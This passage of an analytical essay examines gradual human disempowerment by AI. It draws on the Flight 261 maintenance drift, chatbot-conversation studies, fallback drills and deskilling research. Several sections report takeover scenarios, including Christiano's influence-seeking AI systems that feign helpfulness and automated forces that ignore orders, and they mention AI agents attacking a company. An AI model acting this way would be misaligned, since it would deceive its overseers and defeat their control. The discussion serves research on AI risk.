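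The airline had two safeguards, regular greasing and a check for wear in the nut, in which mechanics measured the play between its threads and the screw's. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), they had to replace the parts if the play exceeded 0.040 inches. This limit was fixed, so the check did not have a moving baseline, but the time between checks changed.

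In 1985, Alaska greased the screw every 700 flight hours. By 1996, it was greasing it every eight months, or about every 2,550 flight hours. The interval had grown by an average of about 12 per cent a year. Alaska also lengthened the time between wear checks to 30 months, or about 9,550 flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted both changes.

These intervals could seem reasonable at the time. The airline justified its greasing interval by "demonstrated reliability", according to The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000). Figures that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, reported in 1991 partly supported this. Airlines flying the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-83, greased the screw every 804 hours on average and saw 0.0013 inches of wear per 1,000 hours. Airlines flying the older DC-9 greased it less often, every 1,329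 hours on average, and saw slightly less wear. At the MD-80's average wear rate, the play would grow by about 0.012 inches between two of Alaska's checks, less than a third of the limit.

Some assemblies wore much faster than average. In 1967, the manufacturer reported that six DC-9 assemblies were wearing at 0.0056 to 0.0073 inches per 1,000 hours. It then changed the screw's materials and how it was made to reduce wear, but in 1990 an airline reported another DC-9 nut wearing at 0.0057 inches per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a new nut could exceed the wear limit after about 5,300 hours and fly for another 4,300 before Alaska's next check. McDonnell Douglas considered the 1990 case atypical, but it sent a letter repeating its advice to grease the screw every 600 hours. NTSB investigators confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department had received the letter.

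Two administrative practices made the trend harder to see. Mechanics did not have to record a measurement that was within the limit, so the check could show whether a nut had failed but not necessarily how fast it was wearing. The FAA could also accept some changes without examining them. The form for Alaska's 1997 switch to a different grease lacked required signatures. The FAA's inspector later said that such changes counted as accepted unless the agency objected in writing, and that he did not know whether anybody had looked at this one. The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause of the wear.

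The aircraft had its last wear check in late September 1997, after 17,699 flight hours, according to the aviation website Code7700. Its next was due around the end of March 2000, two months after the crash. NTSB investigators concluded that the extended greasing interval made it more likely that one missed or inadequate greasing would cause excessive wear, and that the extended interval between checks let the wear continue until the threads failed. The aircraft had no fail-safe mechanism to prevent catastrophe if the threads failed.

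After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect every MD-80. According to AVM Mag, inspectors found two more aircraft with severely worn nuts, both belonging to Alaska Airlines.

### When users like what is happening

One study has looked for slow change in the way people use AI. *Who's in Charge?*, mentioned earlier for its account of situational disempowerment, is an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used AI models to rate each conversation for three kinds of risk:

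- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could lead a user to believe something false, for example by confirming that strangers are conspiring against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write in a message that ends a relationship, and sends the chatbot's words unchanged.

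They also rated four conditions that might increase the risk: treating the chatbot as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, relying on it and being personally vulnerable.

*Who's in Charge?* reports that severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. The rates for the other two kinds were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Markers of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

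These figures describe potential effects. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against her own values were even rarer, at 0.048 and 0.018 per cent respectively. The researchers think these two percentages are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report regret.

To look for a trend, the researchers applied the same criteria to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Part of the rise came from more conversations on sensitive subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. New models, a change in who gives feedback, and greater willingness to confide in a chatbot may all have contributed, but the researchers can't separate these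 explanations using this data.

The ratings are the most troublesome finding for anyone designing an alarm. In all three categories, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave high ratings to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own.

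Suppose that 70 per cent of ordinary conversations get a thumbs up, compared with 80 per cent of disempowering ones. If the disempowering share rises from 2 to 10 per cent, overall approval rises from 70.2 to 71 per cent. A circuit breaker set to trip when satisfaction falls would not trip, and the company's managers would see a small improvement. If engineers also trained the chatbot to earn higher ratings, they might make the problem worse. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. That test used 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke such answers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

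High ratings don't prove that users are mistaken. Some people may sincerely want to defer to an adviser, as patients do to doctors, and *Who's in Charge?* does not treat deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may have lost nothing she needs. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Even so, satisfaction is a poor alarm for harms that users don't recognise, though it can reveal those they do.

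The study is also limited to one company's chatbot, and it examines conversations one at a time, so it can't follow a person over months. Its automated ratings were within one level of severity of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but they were sometimes wrong. Its main limit is that it measures situational disempowerment, not people's influence over society. Still, a similar survey problem could arise at the benefits agency, where claimants who get fast payments and polite letters might report rising satisfaction every year while they lose any means of changing the rules.

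### Drift without an accident

Drift into failure seems to describe the agency well. Budget cuts and heavy workloads both favour more delegation, each step resembles the last, and the ministry approves them all. But gradual disempowerment might produce no event comparable to the crash of Flight 261, which left investigators a wreck to examine, led to inspections of other aircraft and ended any argument about whether the nut was safe. Unless it eventually caused a visible collapse, nobody would open an inquiry into an agency that had paid every claim on time.

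The safety boundary is also harder to define at the agency. Kroll and colleagues explain that safety engineering starts by defining the losses a system must avoid. Everybody at Alaska Airlines agreed that a crash was a loss, and engineers could express the danger in thousandths of an inch. At the agency, claimants and the ministry might not agree on what counts as a loss. Kroll and colleagues also reject discussions of hypothetical AI catastrophes that draw attention away from risks in existing systems, so they might object to this use of their field's ideas.

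A more general objection is that people recognise drift only in hindsight. Readers who know that Flight 261 crashed see each longer maintenance interval as a step towards the crash, when they might otherwise have seen efficient maintenance. Three weeks after the accident, The Seattle Times still reported that nothing had linked it to lubrication and that a manufacturing defect was possible. Nearly three years later, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), the NTSB found that the FAA had repeatedly allowed less frequent greasing and checks without good reason. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that the origins of creeping crises are also easy to see only afterwards.

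The objection is strong but does not cover everything. Before the crash, anyone with the manufacturer's letters could have multiplied the worst reported wear rate by the time between checks and found that the result exceeded the limit. Rasmussen advised identifying the boundaries of safe operation and making them visible to the people doing the work, and warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". To follow this advice, the agency would decide in advance which indicators of human influence to track and what level would be too low.

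Even then, a rising share of delegated decisions would not be enough to show that claimants were losing influence. Suppose 100 agencies all go from delegating 10 per cent of their decisions to delegating 100 per cent in five years, and claimants lose their influence at five of them. A historian who studied only those five would find the same steady rise at each and might call it drift, but an alarm based on that rise would have been wrong about the other 95. Someone would also first have to find out which five agencies they were, whereas aviation investigators can tell which aircraft crashed.

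## Does slow loss of influence end in a visible collapse?

People might never find out that an agency's claimants had lost their influence, depending on how the process ends. It might end in an obvious disaster, such as a power failure that overwhelms an already weakened society, in which case tools that absorb shocks would clearly be useful. But institutions might also keep working indefinitely without regard to what people want, or people might rebel before losing much influence.

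### Small harms that add up to a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI system causes a single sudden disaster. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience. Eventually an event, which can be modest if society is fragile enough, triggers an irreversible collapse.

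She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Citizens censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching.

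Each problem looks survivable on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because each has a crisis at home and years of disinformation have divided the public. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A toy model illustrates how outage tools could delay a collapse. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, this capacity falls by 4 a year, and the worst shock in any year has size 40. After 15 years, the worst shock exceeds what the society can absorb. If fallbacks and provider diversity halve the effect of every shock, this happens after 20 years. If they also slow the erosion to 2 a year, because fewer small failures do lasting damage, it happens after 40 years.

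On Kasirzadeh's account, shock absorption helps directly. But much of the erosion in her scenario comes from unemployment, surveillance and propaganda, which a standby model doesn't address, so the five-year delay is the closer match. Surviving the blackout also wouldn't give people their influence back. If engineers restored the power within an hour, the citizens of 2040 would still be under surveillance and many would still be out of work, though they would be alive to try to change this.

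A good record of recovery would not refute her hypothesis either. In her diagram, the accumulative path zigzags because society partly recovers from individual disruptions while becoming more fragile overall. She therefore proposes monitors in each sector who share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as an illustration and doesn't estimate how likely it is. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That connectedness is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody could recover, since most economies recovered from the pandemic.

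### Institutions that keep working

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, can happen without a sudden shock. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that crime and petty corruption might fall and public services become more efficient. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, such as vast computing centres performing calculations that mean nothing to people. Tools designed for AI outages would have no sudden disruption to respond to.

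They also give a reason why collapse might become less likely as people lose influence. Past societies committed terrible abuses, but they all ran on human labour, so a system that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. This limited how badly a society could treat its members for long. If AI replaced workers, soldiers and officials, that limit might disappear. For example, the power company could keep every line running even if competition from AI priced households out of heating.

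A person can consistently think that a slow loss of influence might or might not end in a visible collapse. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes both endings, which he calls a "bang" and a "whimper". The whimper begins because measurable goals are easier to pursue than the things people actually care about. For example, a police force can lower reported crime by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crimes. AI widens the gap between what is measured and what people want because it can try so many strategies. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to fix. Informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, partly because they really are getting richer, and there may never be a time when most of them agree that something is. Countries that slow down fall behind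 economically and militarily.

Christiano's "bang" scenario assumes that training produces some AI systems that seek influence, which Kulveit and colleagues don't need to assume. These systems behave helpfully as long as doing so gains them influence. Eventually society becomes unable to recover if many automated systems fail together, and the influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off the first failures. These create conditions that the training of other systems didn't cover, so those systems fail too. Afterwards, people face powerful AI systems that they probably can't get rid of.

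Christiano thinks the slow decline could turn into a sudden one. He also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders issue an order and discover that their automated forces ignore it.

Christiano's "bang", a cascade of automation failures, would severely test a machine fallback, which might fail for the same reasons as the system it replaced. He finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a cascade without a large and expensive effort to reduce their dependence on fragile machines. At the benefits agency, keeping caseworkers practised at deciding claims would contribute to that effort, whereas adding a second AI model would not. In his "whimper", where people lose influence slowly without a collapse, the agency would never have reason to use either fallback.

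### Resistance and reversal

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would remain passive for long enough to reach these endings. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues use only feedback that reinforces the risk. Feedback can also work against a trend, for example if protests grow as more people lose their jobs. He sets out several social mechanisms that could redirect the process:

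| Mechanism | How it works | Possible effect on human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe about AI, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money | Depends on what they come to believe |
| Mobilisation | People who lose work or autonomy organise against AI, and people whose income depends on AI organise to defend it | Depends on which side wins |
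| Lock-in | Early choices become costly to reverse, as with the railway gauge that Britain's Gauge Act settled in 1846 | Preserves early choices, whether good or bad |
| Differences between countries | Laws, welfare systems and political control make AI spread at different speeds | People in some countries may keep more influence than others |
| Attachment and reactance | Some people bond with AI companions, while others resist systems that seem to restrict their freedom | Attachment encourages adoption, and reactance encourages resistance |

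Jedlička's historical examples of mobilisation include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, but thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals. He also describes a "social singularity", the point at which people's reaction to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to redirect its development. On this view, warnings about disempowerment could help to prevent it.

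Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". They worry mainly about coordination. Corporate lobbying could defeat laws to protect jobs, and they expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it exerts any pressure. Automated police and soldiers would also be less likely than humans to refuse orders.

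They add that a rescue by one institution can create a new weakness. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Jedlička overstates his case when he says they leave out opposing forces, because they discuss protest, democratic control and checks between institutions, and argue that AI could weaken or subvert all of these. But they do not show that AI would do so before people rebelled.

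The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike by caseworkers at the benefits agency would stop most payments while they decide 80 per cent of claims, but would delay only a few once they decide 5 per cent. People therefore have more leverage if they mobilise while institutions still need them, although voters and courts might still give later protesters some.

Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a gradual scenario might run for a long time before a revolt interrupted it. He also concedes that expecting societies to correct themselves because they often have before may reflect survivorship bias. His mechanisms make a smooth decline less certain, but they don't show that people would regain their influence.

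### Failures as warnings

If people have to resist early, they need a reason to, and a visible failure could provide one. Christiano suspects that society may not manage to respond to the danger from AI until it has had a clear warning. He adds that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may get no medium-sized warnings. The agency's standby model could have this effect on a small scale by sparing the minister awkward questions.

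When a tool hides a failure, how much is lost depends on what people would have done about it. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public database of harms from AI and other automated systems. Those responsible made some kind of statement in 51 per cent of cases, and some reform followed in 28 per cent. Only 7 per cent led to a change in law or policy, and 4 per cent led a company or agency to withdraw a product or feature.

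These figures are rough, especially for the rarer outcomes. A language model did most of the classification, and it identified responses correctly 87 per cent of the time in a comparison with human coders. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it may miss reforms that organisations made quietly. It also covers AI harms in general, which makes it only indirect evidence about outages.

Slow changes are particularly unlikely to appear in such a database. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate individual is far more likely to get through these steps than harm to a whole system. The agency's handover of decisions would probably go undetected.

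Suppose each visible outage at the agency has an independent 7 per cent chance of leading to a change in policy. Ten outages in ten years would give a 52 per cent chance of at least one change, and a standby model that hid nine of them would cut this to 7 per cent. But most of the changes would probably concern reliability. If one in ten concerned how much the agency delegates, the chance of at least one such change would be about 7 per cent with ten visible outages and 0.7 per cent with one. Gaining those extra 6 points would mean nine more days on which thousands of people waited for housing and disability payments.

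This is a bad tradeoff, especially since the agency could publish a record of every switch to the standby model, or use planned interruptions to learn about its dependence. But the loss is real if the agency installs the standby model and does neither.

### Repair, reform and retreat

Responses to failure vary, and they can include lasting reform. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can investigate the causes of major incidents and change its safety rules as a result. But the purpose of these changes is to make plants run more safely. A similar rule at the benefits agency might require a second data centre, which would leave the caseworkers' share of decisions unchanged.

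Sometimes a society retreats from a technology altogether. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused harm too small to measure, according to AI Impacts, a research project that has compiled a list of past warning signs. Yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. The accident was only part of the cause, because safety regulation was already getting stricter and companies had already cancelled many planned plants. It reinforced an existing change, which is less than people who hope for a warning usually expect one to do.

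People also don't need a breakdown before they act. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits incidents of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with several changes in policy, and cites the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in Britain's visa process as an example. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that Chicago announced in February 2024 that it would end its contract for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots, and settled a related class action in August 2025. The complaint was about the system's reliability and how much the city trusted it, and no outage was involved. Cases like these weaken the argument that hiding outages removes an essential source of correction. They also bear more directly on influence, because people were contesting how a system made decisions about them.

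*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, argues that a disaster serves as a warning only if people already have a worldview that explains why it matters. For example, when the benefits agency's system goes down, a journalist who thinks of it as a website will ask when it will be back, while one who has read about delegating decisions to AI might ask who else can decide a claim.

Another post, *Warning shots*, gives more reason to hope that politicians will act before a disaster. It argues that public statements can be enough to prompt them, as can less harmful events such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, so politicians who understand this have a strong reason to act before one happens. That reason is weaker for gradual disempowerment, which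 could happen without any single incident that threatens their lives.

A severe failure could also bring more automation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to model a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. If two competitors each believe that the winner's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which both would lose 100, each expects to lose 10 whoever wins. If an accident convinces them that both would lose 200, each one's expected loss rises to 20 but is still the same whoever wins, so neither has any more reason to let the other go first.

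The effect is worse if each competitor trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose each puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if it wins and 15 per cent if its rival does. Winning reduces the expected loss by 10 before the accident and by 20 afterwards, so the accident makes both hurry. The paper allows for an exception if the accident is severe enough to make governments change the rewards of the race, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. The result is theoretical and applies to a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It doesn't establish how often real accidents have this effect.

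The benefits agency isn't in that kind of race, but its minister might also compare machines with people. If caseworkers who hadn't decided a claim by hand for years spent the outage making mistakes on paper forms, she could reasonably conclude that the agency needed a second AI system and could close its manual unit. If they had practised and got most of the urgent payments out by the evening, she would have a reason to keep the caseworkers.

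## Fallbacks: being able to do without AI and being needed

The best reason to think that preparing for outages also protects human influence is that people who can run a service without AI can refuse it or set conditions for using it. For example, a minister who dislikes how an AI system decides disability claims can threaten to switch it off, but the threat is empty if no staff can decide the claims without it.

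Some industrial workers once refused automation in this way. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on the people who supervise automated machinery, mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. They could do this because they still knew how to run the plant. But a manager's presence was enough to stop them, so their skill did not give them the authority to refuse automation.

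### What each kind of fallback preserves

A machine fallback keeps the service running but doesn't help anyone do without AI. If the benefits agency's main model fails and a second one takes over, claimants get paid, but a machine still decides who qualifies.

A human fallback also keeps the service running, though usually more slowly, and it preserves knowledge that people can use at other times. Caseworkers who decide claims by hand one week every quarter know which rules cause hardship and can tell whether a refusal makes sense. They could also draft different rules for the minister to consider, which nobody at the agency could do in the ten-year story.

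The people who hold this knowledge may not be the people whose influence is at stake. Caseworkers have the skill, the minister decides whether to use it, and claimants live with the results. A well-practised unit gives the minister a choice she would otherwise lack, but this helps claimants only if they can influence her decision.

### The 72-hour test

The Effective Altruism Forum proposal mentioned earlier is about whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI. It distinguishes legal permission to press the stop button from knowing when to press it and what to do next. An organisation with only the permission has a fake fallback. The proposal suggests that a real fallback at a chemical plant needs at least five parts.

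Operators would turn the AI off, or reduce it to an adviser, if its input data were corrupt, if its control actions became unstable, or if pressure or temperature neared the level at which safety equipment shuts the plant down. They could also do so if something seemed wrong to them, which is an unusual trigger among outage tools because it doesn't require a measurement to cross a threshold.

Console operators could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant AI team. Shift supervisors would decide how long to keep the AI off. Security staff would investigate but could not veto urgent safety decisions.

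**Time to safe manual control** is how long staff take to get the process stable within safe limits without AI. A plant might set a target of 30 minutes and time its crews in drills. In the proposal's hypothetical exercise, a crew must manually control a distillation column that has run with an AI optimiser for three years. The crew expects to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but could need much longer, partly because the dashboard that summarised the safety margins is gone. One junior operator knows how to run the column without the optimiser only from training slides.

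Under the proposal, everyone would know in advance which tools they would lose in an AI outage. In most documented plants, operators would keep their control screens, hardwired alarms, emergency stops and written procedures. They would lose the AI's suggested settings, its sorting of alarms and its forecasts of equipment failures. Staff who normally rely on these might feel they were working blind, so the proposal recommends testing for this before a serious incident.

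The AI would regain authority in stages. Engineers would first find the cause of the failure and check the AI's data and models. The AI would then start in the advisory role described earlier.

The exercise is invented, and the proposal contains no measurements from real drills. It also lets each institution decide how much service it must maintain. By the fifth year, the benefits agency receives 800 cases a day and its remaining caseworkers can decide 60 with overtime. Over three working days without AI, 2,400 cases would arrive and staff would decide 180. If 50 cases a day were urgent because the claimants would otherwise lose their homes, staff could decide them all and the agency might reasonably pass the test. The 2,220 undecided cases would wait until the AI system came back.

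If the minister switched the system off for good, the agency would fall behind by 740 cases every day. Caseworkers make two decisions a day each, so the agency would need 370 more of them, and training them would take almost four years if it could train 100 a year. The agency could therefore pass the 72-hour test and still be unable to refuse AI. A test of whether it could refuse AI would have to measure how quickly it could restore full service without AI, and whether it still had enough experienced staff to train the new caseworkers.

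### Why unused skills fade

Bainbridge explained why people who supervise automation become poor substitutes for it. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. She will also probably have to take over after something has gone wrong, when the task demands more skill than usual.

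Knowledge fades as well. People easily recall only what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute for practice. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds doesn't have that time.

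She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. But the better the automation works, the less practice staff get on the job, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. At the benefits agency, the training budget would have to rise as outages became rarer, whereas most finance departments would expect it to fall.

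Some skills last longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that plans and follows the route. They could still read the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the relevant automation off.

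The pilots did worse at tasks that required them to keep track of the flight and reason about it. When they had to navigate without the computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. The researchers also disabled a warning system without telling the pilots and then made instruments fail. In one test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

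Pilots made more navigation errors if their thoughts wandered from the flight more often. Paying close attention to the automation might therefore preserve some skill, but a correlation can't prove it. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, which is awkward for anyone planning fallback drills. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar failures. The sample was a small group of volunteers, and nobody had tested them earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost.

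*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics before and after the arrival of AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

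In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, they found one in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, a higher rate than without it in the same months but not higher than before they began using it.

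The AI may not have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that statistical adjustment probably didn't fully correct for this. The study also lacks data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier or more tired doctors may have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists because Poland had suspended its screening programme.

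Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. He suggests that they may instead have changed their habits in a way that affected their work on days without AI. In an AI outage, the difference between lost skill and changed habits would matter mainly after the first few days. A doctor who had become less attentive might recover within a week, whereas one who had lost the skill would need retraining. Patients examined on the first day would be worse off in both cases.

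The study also raises a doubt about rotas. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, so if the AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent practice was not enough to prevent it. Caseworkers who decide claims by hand for one week in every quarter would get much less practice, working without AI for less than 8 per cent of their time.

None of this shows that the clinics should remove the AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of this gap exists because the doctors in such trials had already got used to AI and did worse without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining each trial's design.

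Studies of experienced pilots and doctors also leave out people who never learn the skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. Spotting what a contract leaves out takes judgement that lawyers acquire by drafting hundreds of contracts themselves. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how this could spread through an organisation. Managers see plausible AI output and conclude that AI has replaced the skill behind it. They hire fewer beginners, so fewer people become experts, and the shortage may become obvious only when something breaks. Rohde's argument is conceptual, draws mostly on software development, and does not measure the risk.

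People are also unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are much more capable, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to time people in a drill instead of asking them whether they could cope without AI.

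Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, would question the value of preserving human judgement. His *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore AI advice when it would help them most. He proposes that decision makers commit in advance to defer to AI. If he is right, a caseworker who overrules her agency's AI system may introduce more errors than she corrects. But his argument concerns the quality of decisions, and a system can apply a rule accurately even if most claimants oppose the rule. Somebody who wants to replace the rule needs to understand how it works, even if she would apply it less well than the AI system does.

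### When people lose access to AI

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, two economists at Monash University, used the ban as a natural experiment to study software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change among users in other European countries over the same days, to separate the ban's effect from anything that affected all the countries alike.

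*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The result attracted attention, but it referred to releases, which are packaged versions of software ready for others to install. A developer had only about a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing one on a given day, and broader measures of activity showed no statistically significant change.

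Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that analysis with one of more than 36,000 users. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the ban's first two working days, and the quality of their work improved. One possible reason is that they had been losing time to faulty ChatGPT answers they couldn't easily recognise.

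This is encouraging but weak evidence that humans can serve as a fallback. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few developers had had time to forget how to program without it. They could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and the chatbots Claude and Bard. They could also evade the ban with software that disguised their location, and the 2023 paper found that use of this software rose. Losing one supplier early in the spread of AI is very different from losing all AI after ten years of relying on it.

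Service outages are even harder to interpret. The 340,000 complaints about ChatGPT on 3 September 2026 show that many people noticed it was down, but not how well they worked without it. Users can also wait out a half-hour outage, so it provides little evidence of whether they could manage for a month.

### Being needed

If every human fallback works, people can run everything without AI. That gives them independence from the AI system, but they might still lack indispensability, which is an institution's need for their work, money or consent. A family that grows all its own food is independent of the state but not indispensable to it. Caseworkers were in the opposite position in the agency's first year. The agency couldn't pay claimants without them, even though they couldn't live without their wages.

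A bargaining example shows how being able to do without AI differs from being needed. Suppose people and the AI side, meaning whoever controls the AI systems, can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, people can produce 60 alone and the AI side can produce nothing. Cooperation therefore adds a surplus of 40. If they split it equally, people get 60 + 20 = 80.

If people lose skills until they can produce only 20 alone, the surplus grows to 80 and they get 20 + 40 = 60. Total output hasn't changed, but people have lost a quarter of their income because they have less to fall back on. So far, the example supports the case for human fallback.

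Now suppose AI improves until the two sides together produce 1,000, and the AI side could produce 940 without people. People have kept all their skills and can still produce 60 alone. Cooperation adds nothing, because 940 + 60 is already 1,000, so there is no surplus to split and people get 60.

| Situation | Output together | People alone | AI side alone | People get | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
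| People keep their skills, AI needs them | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| People lose skills, AI needs them | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| People keep their skills, AI hardly needs them | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 60 | 6% |
| People lose skills, AI hardly needs them | 1,000 | 20 | 940 | 40 | 4% |

In general, let Y be the output of both sides together, H what people can produce alone, and A what the AI side can produce alone. As long as cooperation produces at least as much as separation, people get

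H + (Y − H − A) ÷ 2 = [H + (Y − A)] ÷ 2.

H measures people's independence from AI. Y − A measures how indispensable they are, since it is the output that would be lost if they withdrew. People's income is the average of the two. Keeping their skills is worth 20 to them in both economies, but that is 20 per cent of total output in the first and only 2 per cent in the second.

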